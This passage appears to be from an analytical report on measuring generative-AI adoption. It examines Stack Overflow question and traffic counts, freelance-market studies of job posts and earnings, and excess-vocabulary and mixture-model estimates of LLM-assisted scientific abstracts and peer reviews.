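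Experts may have left too. In *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, Amir (2026) reports on research from Auckland which concludes that AI pushed expert contributors away from Stack Overflow. According to the headline, quality "decays exponentially" after AI arrives. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in how members voted on posts up to mid-2023, so any decline in quality either came later or did not show up in votes.

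Experts may have left Stack Overflow for two main reasons, which have different implications for AI diffusion. They may have had fewer questions to answer because the askers went to AI, in which case the experts need not use AI themselves. Or AI-written answers may have made expertise less visible, and so less rewarding to display. The share of unanswered questions might help distinguish the two, since it should rise if experts leave faster than askers. Gallea found a rise of about 2 percentage points for Python relative to R, but the share would also rise if the questions had become harder.

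Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, classified members by their posts in the year before ChatGPT's release. They called members whose posts were at least 80% questions "consumers" and those whose posts were at least 80% answers "producers". In the year after the release, consumers asked less and answered more, while producers answered less.

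Part of this would have happened without ChatGPT. A person who happened to post nine questions and one answer in the sorting year counts as a consumer, but will probably have a less lopsided record the next year. Because the sorting year ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, this drift would begin that day and look like an effect of ChatGPT. The drift would not explain another finding, that consumers' answers became more similar to those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. This suggests some members were using AI to write answers despite the ban.

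Departures also lead to more departures. Kim and colleagues cite research in which contributors lose motivation as others leave, because they get less help and less company. A programmer who gives up on Stack Overflow because nobody replies any more adds to the fall in the count without having switched to AI. The 99% fall since November 2022 therefore does not mean that AI replaced 99% of the site's usefulness, or that 99% of its members use AI.

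### Counts that change with the date of the query

The Data Explorer contains only questions that still exist. When a moderator or the author deletes a question, it disappears from the month it was posted, so anyone who runs the same query later gets different counts for past months. PPC Land published results from a query run in early August 2026, and KIberblick's query is from late October.

| Month | August query | October query |
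|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

The count for July 2026 fell by 19% in about eleven weeks. Partway through that period, in mid-August, it stood at 1,304, according to *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The count for March 2014 fell by only 35 questions over the same eleven weeks. Most deletions evidently come soon after posting, so counts for the newest months are always higher at first than they will be later. The September 2026 count of 969 was less than a month old when queried and has probably shrunk since.

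PPC Land points out that older months have had more time to lose questions to deletion, so the true fall from the peak is probably steeper than the recorded 99%. Researchers could avoid this problem by saving the data at regular intervals and counting each month's questions after the same amount of time.

Deletion can't explain why the counts for December 2025 and June 2026 went up. Moderators can restore deleted questions, and the company can reclassify posts, but either would have to happen on a large scale to raise June's count by 58%. One of the two articles may also contain an error. In the August figures, July was 34% higher than June, and PPC Land wondered whether the decline had stopped. In the October figures, July was 31% lower than June. Monthly changes of a few hundred questions are now too unreliable to interpret.

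### The dispute over visits

Most people who use Stack Overflow never post. They find an old answer through a search engine and leave, so visits could remain high even if people stopped asking new questions. Visits are harder to measure than questions, because outsiders depend on the company's tracking or on estimates.

In the summer of 2023, the engineer Ayhan Fuat Çelik published *The Fall of Stack Overflow*, an analysis of traffic data that the site shows to members with more than 25,000 reputation points. It estimated that traffic had fallen by about 50% in a year and a half. According to *The Mess at Stack Overflow*, Çelik later reduced the estimate to 35% because a change in how the site classified a tracking cookie seemed to account for about 15 percentage points of the fall.

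The company replied that traffic was actually down about 5% from 2022. It had reclassified the Google Analytics cookie in May 2022, after which Google Analytics recorded fewer visitors. In September 2022 it moved to a new version of the software but did not update the page that Çelik used. These changes in measurement came a few months before ChatGPT, so a careless reader could easily have mistaken the recorded drop for an early effect of AI.

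The company, which had an interest in reporting a small number, acknowledged a fall of about 14% in April 2023 and attributed it to developers trying GPT-4. Similarweb estimated a fall of 17.7% for that month, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo describes Similarweb's figures as changes from one month to the next, but they are more plausible as comparisons with the same month a year earlier, because the average monthly fall of 6% it reports since the start of 2022 would have left the site with about 40% of its traffic by March 2023. If they are year-on-year figures, the company and Similarweb roughly agree about April. Burtch and colleagues also used Similarweb's data, comparing Stack Overflow with a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked its own before ChatGPT's release. They estimated that by March 2023 the site had lost about 12% of its daily visits, or a million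 people a day, relative to that mix.

Questions fell faster than visits. DevClass, a news site for developers, ran its own query and found 22% to 26% fewer questions in each month from April to July 2023 than in the same month of 2022. The real fall was probably larger, because Stack Overflow had had a year longer to delete the 2022 questions. Gergely reports that the company accepted that question-and-answer activity was "definitely down". AI seems to have displaced asking new questions before it displaced reading old answers.

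The company made a similar argument on 29 October 2026, after news that the count had dropped below 1,000. Its post, *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, argues that people now reach the same knowledge in other ways. AI companies train models on the site's answers, so a programmer may get them from an assistant without visiting. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check what AI told them. It also cites its 2026 survey of developers, in which 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. The survey had more than 30,000 participants, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

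The 64% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many visits the site lost. It is consistent with the studies of question difficulty. People who no longer use the site were less likely to hear of the survey, so the true share may be higher.

Wikipedia's traffic has changed much less. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers. The 8% depends on how well Wikipedia's operators can tell people from crawlers, since a better filter would lower the human count even if people visited just as often. Kim and colleagues cite a more specific sign of AI use, which is that views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. Stack Overflow shows a similar pattern across programming languages. The 8% fall in visits is not comparable with the 99% fall in Stack Overflow's questions, because most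 people visit Wikipedia to read.

### Why the 2023 comparison no longer works

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues extended their count of Stack Overflow posts to the spring of 2024, by which time weekly posts had fallen from 60,000 to 30,000 in two years. They did not extend the difference-in-differences analysis because, in their words, the comparison sites "are no longer valid counterfactuals". By then there were many more models, including some that people could use in Russia and China, and the models had become much better at mathematics.

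The mathematics forums were a good comparison in early 2023 because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Han and colleagues now list mathematical olympiad problems among the tasks that AI can solve. In a hypothetical example, AI has cut posts on Stack Overflow by 95% and posts on a mathematics forum by 80%. Stack Overflow has kept 5% of its posts and the forum 20%, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. If more people then use AI and the forum's posts also end up 95% lower, the estimate falls to zero, which is still a lower bound but a useless one.

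The other designs have become less useful in the same way. Burtch and colleagues could use the previous winter as a baseline because it came before ChatGPT. The last winter before ChatGPT was five years ago, and much besides AI has changed since. A comparison of Python with R depends on AI being worse at R, and that gap shrinks as models improve. Comparing languages or topics, as Han and colleagues do, still shows where AI displaced questions first, but it cannot show how many questions AI displaced in total when every topic is affected.

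The causal estimates therefore cover a period in which posts on the site fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. For the much larger fall since then, the only counterfactual available is the trend from before ChatGPT. Using it means assuming that the trend accounts for everything else that might have changed how programmers look for help over four years.

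## Freelance markets: changes in posted jobs and earnings

On a freelance site such as Upwork, clients post jobs, such as editing a brochure or building a web page, and hire from the freelancers who bid. If posts for one kind of work fall after the release of an AI tool that can do it, clients may be using the tool instead of hiring. Unlike questions on Stack Overflow, these jobs have prices, so researchers can measure lost earnings as well as lost posts.

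Freelance work should change in response to AI sooner than ordinary employment does. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, employment contracts are rigid and bundle varied tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and managing staff. An employer can't easily lay off someone who spends only a fifth of their time writing a newsletter, but a client who buys newsletters one at a time can stop posting the job. "There is little friction in this marketplace," said Xiang Hui, an economist who studies Upwork, in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), an article from his business school.

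Clients also attach skill tags to each post, which makes jobs easy to sort. Researchers can download posts or freelancers' whole work histories in bulk.

These records mostly reflect AI use by clients. A translator who corrects a ChatGPT draft completes one job, just like a translator who works unaided, so every freelancer on a site could be using AI without any change in the number of posts.

### Sorting jobs into exposed and comparison groups

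The four main studies all use difference-in-differences around the release of ChatGPT, but they choose their groups in different ways.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, chose writing, proofreading and copyediting as the exposed occupations and compared about 80,000 freelancers across these and less exposed ones. Earlier research had ranked writing among the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT. Writing was also by far the most common type of work in Google searches that combined "GPT" with a type of work.

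Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, used an algorithm to group skill tags that often appear together. Their exposed groups were writing, engineering, and software, app and web development. Their comparison groups, which they call manual-intensive, were data entry, audio services and video services. They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already changed it, and cryptocurrency work because that industry was in a downturn.

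In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided 1.6 million jobs into 1,082 small markets. They matched each skill tag to the most similar of 774 occupations that already had a score for exposure to language models, and split the markets at the median score. This seems to be the median occupation's score, not the median market's, because 917 of the 1,082 markets were in the exposed group. That leaves about 165 for comparison, presumably because most work that people can do remotely involves text or code.

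Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, used construction design as their only comparison market. They paired translators and web developers with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings.

| Study | Site and period | Comparison group | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Freelancers in less exposed occupations | Writers: 2% fewer jobs a month, 5.2% lower earnings |
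| Demirci and colleagues | Undisclosed, July 2021 to July 2023 | Posts for data entry, audio and video | Posts: writing −30%, software −21%, engineering −10%, all three −21% |
| Liu and colleagues | Undisclosed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Less exposed markets | Posts −22%, bids −17%, value of transactions −32% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Undisclosed, May 2022 to October 2023 | Matched construction designers | Translators: 9% fewer jobs, 30% lower earnings. Web developers: 6% more jobs, 67% higher earnings |

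### How large the fall was

The estimates of a decline of about 20% in posts are fairly consistent. Liu and colleagues treat their regression coefficients as percentages, but exact conversion gives declines of 20% for posts ($1 - e^{-0.221}$), 15% for bids and 27% for the value of transactions. However, the two studies that count posts may not be independent. Their datasets have 2,712 and 2,719 skill tags and cover almost the same two years, so both may come from the same site.

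The 21% fall in posts in Demirci and colleagues depends on the comparison group, where posts also fell. The average log number of posts fell by 0.24 for data entry and by 0.07 each for audio and video, which make up that group. It fell by 0.49 for writing, 0.36 for software and 0.24 for engineering, the three exposed groups. The average fall in the exposed groups would be about 12% relative to data entry alone and about 25% relative to audio and video alone. Data entry is also a doubtful choice for a comparison group that AI should hardly affect, since much of it consists of copying text from one format to another.

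Hui and colleagues' figure of 2% looks much smaller, partly because of how they measure jobs. The average freelancer in their data started a job only once every two to three months, so most monthly counts were zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not for counts of zero or one. When a freelancer goes from one job to none, this function falls by 0.88. An average fall of 0.02 therefore corresponds to roughly 0.023 jobs a month, or about 6% of a typical 0.4. They also estimate that a writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level. Writers on Upwork therefore probably lost between 5% and 10% of their jobs.

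Even that may be too low, because Hui and colleagues downloaded profiles once, in April 2023, and so missed anyone who had already closed an account. Their data also cover only five months after the release, compared with eight or nine for the studies of posts.

The most surprising result in that study is that successful freelancers may have lost more income than others. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Hui as saying that each 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 1.7% fall in monthly income. That can't be right as stated. Compounded, it would mean that a freelancer with twice the past earnings of another lost an additional 70% or so of their income, when the average loss was 5.2%. If past earnings entered the regression as a logarithm, the 1.7% would apply to someone who had earned about 2.7 times as much.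 That is a modest difference, and Hui and colleagues call the evidence that top freelancers suffered more only suggestive.

In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labor markets fell 20% to 50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-specific work rose. They also report lower demand for novices in work that AI complements. This doesn't contradict Hui and colleagues, who studied work that AI could replace. A client who still needs a programmer may prefer an experienced one who can check the AI's code.

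### The weaker evidence on image work

Image generators provide a second test, because DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became public several months before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues found that jobs fell 2.1% and earnings fell 5.2% in image-related work, almost the same as for writers. Demirci and colleagues estimate that posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell 17% relative to the comparison group over a year, and 13% before ChatGPT's release.

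The 17% fall in image posts largely disappears if one adds up all the posts. Image work's share of posts on the site rose from 27.6% to 30.2%, while the comparison group's rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, so total image posts fell by only about 1% relative to the comparison group. The regression gives each type of work in each country equal weight, so a country with a few posts a week counts as much as the United States. The 17% therefore describes the average country better than it describes the site as a whole. Adding up all the posts in the same way for ChatGPT gives a fall of 17% instead of 21%, so that result depends much less on the weighting.

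Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image tools. If the two datasets come from the same site, the weighting could partly explain the disagreement.

### The inflection point

Qiao and colleagues found that ChatGPT seemed to hurt translators and help web developers. They explain this with a model in which AI helps freelancers work faster, which lowers their costs, but also lets some clients do without them, which lowers demand.

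In the model, $a$ is the share of the tasks in a job that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. A job costs a freelancer $c$ without AI and $(1-a)c$ with it. $S(a)$ is the most that any client would pay a human, and it falls at an increasing rate as AI improves. If $n$ freelancers compete and $b$ measures how much each extra job lowers the price, each freelancer completes

$$q = \frac{S(a) - (1-a)c}{b(n+1)}$$

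jobs. When AI improves slightly, the top line changes by $S'(a) + c$ per unit of improvement. While AI is weak, few clients give up on freelancers, so the saving $c$ is larger than the loss of demand and freelancers get more work. The inflection point is the level of $a$ at which the two are equal. Beyond it, every improvement in AI reduces freelancers' work.

As an example with invented numbers, let $c = 40$ and $S(a) = 100 - 50a^2$. The top line is then $60 + 40a - 50a^2$, which is highest at $a = 0.4$.

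| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs per freelancer (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 110 |
| 0.4 | 113 |
| 0.6 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 83 |

A 10% rise in jobs could mean that AI does a fifth of the tasks or three-fifths of them, and no change could mean that it does none or four-fifths. The direction of a change in freelance work therefore doesn't show how much people are using AI, even if AI caused the whole change.

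Qiao and colleagues tested the idea with eleven more markets and a second event, the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The model predicts that a market can go from gaining to losing as AI improves, but not the reverse. Of the 13 markets, four went from gaining to losing (financial planning, information security, community management, and corporate and contract law), and none went from losing to gaining.

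The evidence from the four markets that switched is not decisive. The additional effect of GPT-4 was negative in these markets, but the combined effect of the two releases was still positive. Two of the four declines were not statistically significant, and the other two were significant only at the loosest conventional level.

The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. Ten of the 13 markets gained relative to construction design, and the largest gain was in photography, at about 24%. A chatbot is unlikely to have increased photographers' work by that much in less than a year. If demand for construction design was falling for reasons unrelated to chatbots, almost every other market would seem to gain. Interest rates were rising sharply at the time, and higher rates slow building. If the number of jobs for construction designers had fallen by about 6% for such a reason, the gain for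 web developers would disappear.

Other studies also disagree about programming. Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in software posts, and Liu and colleagues found that demand in programming markets fell about as much as in other exposed markets. Qiao and colleagues suggest that they and Liu's team probably studied different platforms. Qiao's team also followed freelancers who were already active before ChatGPT, and established developers can gain work while the market as a whole shrinks.

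The 67% rise in web developers' earnings is almost certainly too large. Developers had a new web development job in only about a fifth of the months in the data, so the regression includes many zeros, and 1 was presumably added to earnings before taking the logarithm. Suppose, out of every 100 freelancers, 7 who would have earned nothing in a month now earn $1,500. The average logarithm rises by 0.07 × 7.3, or 0.51, which corresponds to a 67% increase. But average earnings rise by only $105 a month, about 16% of the $646 that web developers in the full dataset earned on average. The 30% fall for translators has the same problem.

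### When clients move their budgets

On freelance sites, the effects of AI can easily spill over into the comparison group because the same clients buy many kinds of work. A company that no longer pays for blog posts may spend the money on video instead.

Suppose that a site has 100 exposed posts and 100 comparison posts a month, and that both numbers would have stayed the same without AI. AI replaces 15 of the exposed posts, leaving 85. Clients use some of the savings to post 5 more comparison jobs, making 105. Difference-in-differences gives

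$$(85 - 100) - (105 - 100) = -20$$

but the true fall in exposed posts is 15, so the estimate is a third too large. The method treats the 5 extra comparison posts as growth that the exposed group would also have had without AI, when in fact AI caused them. Working in logarithms doesn't help much, since $1 - 0.85/1.05$ still gives a fall of 19%. The site as a whole lost only 10 of its 200 posts, or 5%.

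Hui and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably also reduced work somewhat in the comparison occupations. But if clients also moved their budgets toward those occupations, the estimate could be too large.

Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after ChatGPT's release and found that they shifted toward programming jobs, which paid about 44% more on average. Freelancers with top ratings or higher earnings per bid accounted for most of the shift. Programming posts fell about as much as other exposed posts, but bids on programming jobs fell much less.

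This movement probably has little effect on estimates based on posts, because clients decide what to post. It matters more for estimates based on jobs per freelancer. If writers start bidding on comparison jobs, the freelancers who already did that work win fewer of them. ChatGPT then hurts the comparison group too, so the estimated harm to writers is too small.

### Interest rates, fees and AI-written bids

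Remote work boomed during the pandemic, so some decline in freelance demand was likely even without AI. The US Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, which made borrowing more expensive for companies and fundraising harder for startups. Data entry, audio and video job posts fell by about 12% on average, which gives a rough idea of the general decline.

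Difference-in-differences removes a decline that affects every kind of work equally, but this one may have hit programming and writing harder, because startups buy a lot of software and companies often cut marketing early. Demirci and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends before ChatGPT, when interest rates were already rising. But the comparison included only six kinds of work, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

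Liu and colleagues moved the event date to 30 November 2021 and found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Layoffs at technology companies remain a possible cause, as in the comparison of two winters on Stack Overflow.

They also looked at the exposed markets alone. Posts fell by about 10% at the release and then by a further 5% a month relative to the earlier trend, for a total of roughly 40% by August 2023. That is twice the difference-in-differences estimate of 20%. The gap could come from the general decline, which the comparison group removes, or from the effect of AI on the comparison group. They can't distinguish between the two with their data.

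The best evidence against a purely economic explanation is that job posts fell most for the kinds of work where people were most interested in using ChatGPT. In Demirci and colleagues' data, an increase of one standard deviation in Google searches combining "ChatGPT" with a kind of work was associated with 8% fewer posts for that work. Higher interest rates would also more plausibly have reduced software posts more than writing posts, but writing posts fell more.

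The same dispute exists about ordinary hiring. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, cite research that attributes the fall in entry-level hiring to broader economic forces. They studied 9.4 million US job ads and found that an occupation's exposure to AI changes as employers rewrite jobs. From late 2023, changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for about 39% of the fall in the average ad's exposure, and changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52%. On a freelance site, a client who used to post "write ten articles" might now post "edit ten articles drafted by AI". A count of writing posts would not change, even though the client had started using AI.

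Changes in platform fees and rules could also affect the numbers. The studies compare kinds of work on a single site, so a rule that affected only some kinds would look like an effect of AI. A fee change proportional to each job's price should cancel out in the comparison, but a flat charge would not. Jobs in Qiao and colleagues' data averaged about $320 for translation and $2,226 for web development. A $5 charge per contract would be 1.6% of the first and 0.2% of the second, so it would discourage translation jobs more.

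Freelancers can also use AI to write their applications. Demirci and colleagues found that exposed jobs received 8.6% more bids relative to the comparison jobs, and Liu and colleagues found an increase of about 15%. Both results could come from freelancers using chatbots to apply for more jobs. But total bids fell in Liu and colleagues' exposed markets, just more slowly than posts did. At least up to August 2023, that fits too many freelancers competing for fewer jobs better than it fits a surge in applications. If AI-written bids later became a nuisance, some clients might stop posting jobs. The fall in posts would then be due to freelancers' use of AI rather than clients' use of it.

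### Upwork posts and ChatGPT conversations, 2025–2026

The most recent evidence is *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by six researchers from OpenAI and Upwork, the two companies with the best data. The researchers had access to Upwork's complete record of job posts and a sample of conversations from individual consumer ChatGPT accounts. An AI model sorted 36,896 personal and work conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into Upwork's categories of work, and no researcher read the messages. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI changes freelance work rather than destroying it, and outsiders can't check the conversation data.

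They compared each category's share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2025 with its share in the first half of 2026. The table shows some of the categories, with the relative change calculated from their figures.

| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Change in a year (percentage points) | Relative change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 | −31% |
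| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.4% | 1.1% | −0.30 | −22% |
| Corporate and contract law | 3.9% | 1.3% | +0.49 | +61% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 | +16% |
| Mobile development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +2.27 | +41% |

Writing fits the idea that clients use ChatGPT instead of hiring, but contract law does not. Contract law is fairly common in ChatGPT conversations, yet it gained share on Upwork. It is also one of the markets that Qiao and colleagues thought had passed its inflection point in 2023. People may ask ChatGPT about a contract and then hire a lawyer to check it.

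Web development lost the most share, 1.98 points, but made up only 0.46% of the conversations. The sample leaves out business accounts and other companies' tools, such as Claude Code, so it may miss much of the relevant AI use. But programming tools can also help with mobile development, so they don't explain why it gained share while web development lost it.

Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories from the first half of 2023 to the second half of 2025. They measured how much each category leaned toward AI by dividing its share of ChatGPT conversations by its initial share of Upwork posts. The results fit simple substitution in 43 categories, which either leaned toward AI and lost share of posts or leaned away and gained share. Another six leaned toward AI but gained share, and 14 leaned away but lost share.

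If the direction of change were a coin toss, about 32 categories would fit the pattern, so 43 is more than chance would usually produce. The measure also has a flaw that should weaken the pattern. A category that happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023 would seem to lean away from AI, and would then probably lose share as its posts returned to normal.

These are shares, not totals, and Chin and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. A category's share can grow while its number of posts falls, if other posts fall faster. This may have happened here, because they report that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, which implies that the total was falling. Video's share grew by about a third over the longer period, but the number of video posts may have grown much less.

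Demirci and colleagues put data entry and video in the same comparison group, but the shares of the two have since moved in opposite directions. Anyone repeating the 2023 analysis on recent data would find a much larger fall in writing posts relative to video than relative to data entry.

Upwork also identifies posts in which clients ask for AI skills, require AI tools or want AI output improved. These posts are more direct evidence of AI use by clients than a fall in posts, because the client mentions AI. Chin and colleagues don't report the share of all posts that are AI-related, but such posts account for 13% of the appearances of common task combinations, which suggests that roughly one post in eight is AI-related. Within the same category and month, fixed-price AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than other projects. Among hourly contracts, AI-related work involved about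 41% more hours in the first 90 days, at almost the same hourly rate. Counting only the posts that disappeared would miss this work, although a client who asks for an AI chatbot may not use AI for anything else.

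## Scientific writing: changes in word use

On Stack Overflow and Upwork, AI use shows up mostly as a decline in activity, such as fewer questions or job posts, but in scientific papers it adds certain words to the text. LLMs use these marker words, of which "delve" is the best known, much more often than human writers did before LLMs. Some of them remain in the text after an author has used an LLM to draft or edit it.

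The two most studied archives of papers are PubMed, an index of biomedical papers and their abstracts, and arXiv, where researchers in computer science, physics and mathematics post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Researchers estimate the share of AI-assisted text in a whole collection of papers because a marker word can't prove that a particular author used AI, since people wrote "delve" long before 2022.

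### Excess words in PubMed

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number that earlier years would predict. They compared how often words appeared with the frequency that earlier years would predict, using 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

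1. For each word and each year, they found the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once.
2. They projected each word's share in 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022. They left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted the projected share from the actual one. The result is the frequency gap.
4. They repeated the calculation for sets of words, counting the abstracts that contain at least one word from the set.

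If $f$ is the actual share of abstracts with the word and $h$ is the projected share, the projection is

$$h_{2024} = f_{2022} + 2 \cdot \max(f_{2022} - f_{2021},\ 0)$$

For example, if a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.5% in 2022, its projected share for 2024 would be 3.5%. If it appeared in 6% of abstracts in 2024, the gap would be 2.5 percentage points. If a word's use fell between 2021 and 2022, the projection holds it at its 2022 level, which gives a smaller gap than projecting a further decline. The projection is too low only for words whose use would have grown faster than before for reasons other than AI.

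Rare words had the largest relative increases. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, and "underscores" in 14 times as many. Common words had the largest absolute increases, with "potential" 5.2 percentage points above its projection and "crucial" 3.7 percentage points above.

The gap between the actual and expected shares of abstracts containing a marker word is a lower bound on the share that went through an LLM. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 abstracts (10%) would have contained a marker word anyway, but 235 (23.5%) actually do. At least 135 abstracts must have gained a marker word. If LLMs are the only reason for the gain, at least 13.5% of the abstracts went through one. The true share could be much higher, because the gap misses abstracts that went through an LLM but contain no marker word or would have contained one anyway.

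Kobak and colleagues estimated the gap with two non-overlapping sets of words, one of 291 rarer style words and one of ten common words (across, additionally, comprehensive, crucial, enhancing, exhibited, insights, notably, particularly and within). The gaps were 13.6 and 13.4 points, so they estimated that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The agreement is reassuring, though the team chose both sets to make the gap as large as possible. With more than a million abstracts a year, sampling error is only about 0.04 points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the projection.

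The preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), covers abstracts only up to the end of June 2024 and gives a lower figure of at least 10%, from gaps of 11.1 and 11.0 points. Both versions use the same ten common words, so if the two halves of 2024 had similar numbers of abstracts, the gap for the second half was about 16 points. The higher published figure therefore mostly reflects growth in the second half of the year.

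The bound varies widely between groups of papers. It was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, 7% for the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. This may partly reflect differences in use, since authors who are not native English speakers gain more from an LLM's help. But native speakers may also be better at spotting and deleting an LLM's unnatural words, and selective journals take longer to publish, so more of their 2024 papers were written before LLMs were common. Kobak and colleagues think the true rate everywhere may be closer to the highest bounds, above 30%, because LLM use may be easiest to detect in those groups. The differences between groups are not enough to show whether this is true.

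### The Covid comparison

Applying the same calculation to years before ChatGPT gives a placebo test. Chatbots could not have caused a jump in 2015, so any jump that year shows how much vocabulary changes for other reasons.

In 2015, "ebola" appeared in about ten times as many abstracts as projected, and in 2017 "zika" appeared in 40 times as many. But from 2013 to 2019, no word's share of abstracts exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. Covid then produced the largest shift in word use before LLMs and is a useful comparison.

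| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Words far above their projection | 190 | 454 |
| Kind of word | Almost all about a subject, such as "respiratory" or "remdesivir" | Almost all about style, such as "intricate" or "notably" |
| Gap for a combined set of words | 6.9 points (four words for Covid) | 13.5 points (style words) |

Kobak and colleagues classified each word as a subject word or a style word without seeing its year. Subject words were mostly nouns (79%). Of the 379 style words that jumped in frequency in 2024, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives. They found about 407 style words across 2013 to 2024, so fewer than 30 jumped only in other years.

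This is strong evidence that a new research topic didn't cause the 2024 jump, because a new topic brings its own nouns. The test also shows that the method can detect a known event at the right time. It doesn't rule out a sudden change in writing fashion, although no change of that size happened in the ten years before ChatGPT. A change in who writes papers could also shift the vocabulary, but it would have to be very abrupt.

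### Blending human and AI text

The second method starts from samples of AI writing. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) treat a collection of texts as a mix of human and AI sentences and find the best-fitting proportions.

For a single word the idea is simple algebra. Let $h$ be the share of human sentences that contain the word, $a$ the share of AI sentences that contain it, and $\alpha$ the share of sentences that come from AI. The share of all sentences with the word is then

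$$f = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha = \frac{f-h}{a-h}$$

If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 1.5% of the sentences under study, AI produced 10% of the sentences under study, because their rate is 0.5 percentage points above the human rate and the AI rate is 5 points above it.

With many words, the researchers calculate how probable each sentence $x$ would be if a human had written it, $P(x)$, and if an AI had, $Q(x)$. Both depend on which words $t$ from a chosen list the sentence contains:

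$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} h_t \prod_{t \notin x} (1-h_t), \qquad Q(x) = \prod_{t \in x} a_t \prod_{t \notin x} (1-a_t)$$

They then choose the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

The method requires examples of both human and AI writing. The human examples come from before ChatGPT, and the researchers generate the AI examples themselves. They can then test the method on mixtures with known proportions, such as 10% AI and 90% human.

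Liang and colleagues first applied the method to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess submitted papers. To produce the AI examples, they gave an LLM real papers and the conferences' review instructions. They counted only adjectives. In tests on reviews from before ChatGPT, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportions.

| Where the reviews come from | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after |
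|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | No data | 16.9% |
| 15 Nature portfolio journals | Near zero, within the margin of error | No significant rise |

The figures from before ChatGPT show how large the method's false positives are. The later figures estimate the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed, so 10.6% could mean that a tenth of ICLR reviewers had ChatGPT write their entire reviews or that a fifth had it write half. EMNLP probably had the highest figure because its reviewers study language models.

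The estimates were higher for reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline, and for reviewers who rated their own confidence as low or who replied less to the authors afterward. They were lower for reviews containing "et al.", a sign that the reviewer cited other work. This is consistent with hurried reviewers turning to ChatGPT. Hurried reviewers may also write more generically, but reviewers also hurried before ChatGPT, when the estimate was under 2.5% at all three conferences with earlier data.

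These reviews date from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of how people review now. Later estimates would also be harder to interpret. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) mentions that ICLR has started exploring LLM-assisted review. If a conference supplies the tool, marker words in its reviews no longer show whether reviewers chose to use an LLM themselves.

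### The mixture estimates for papers

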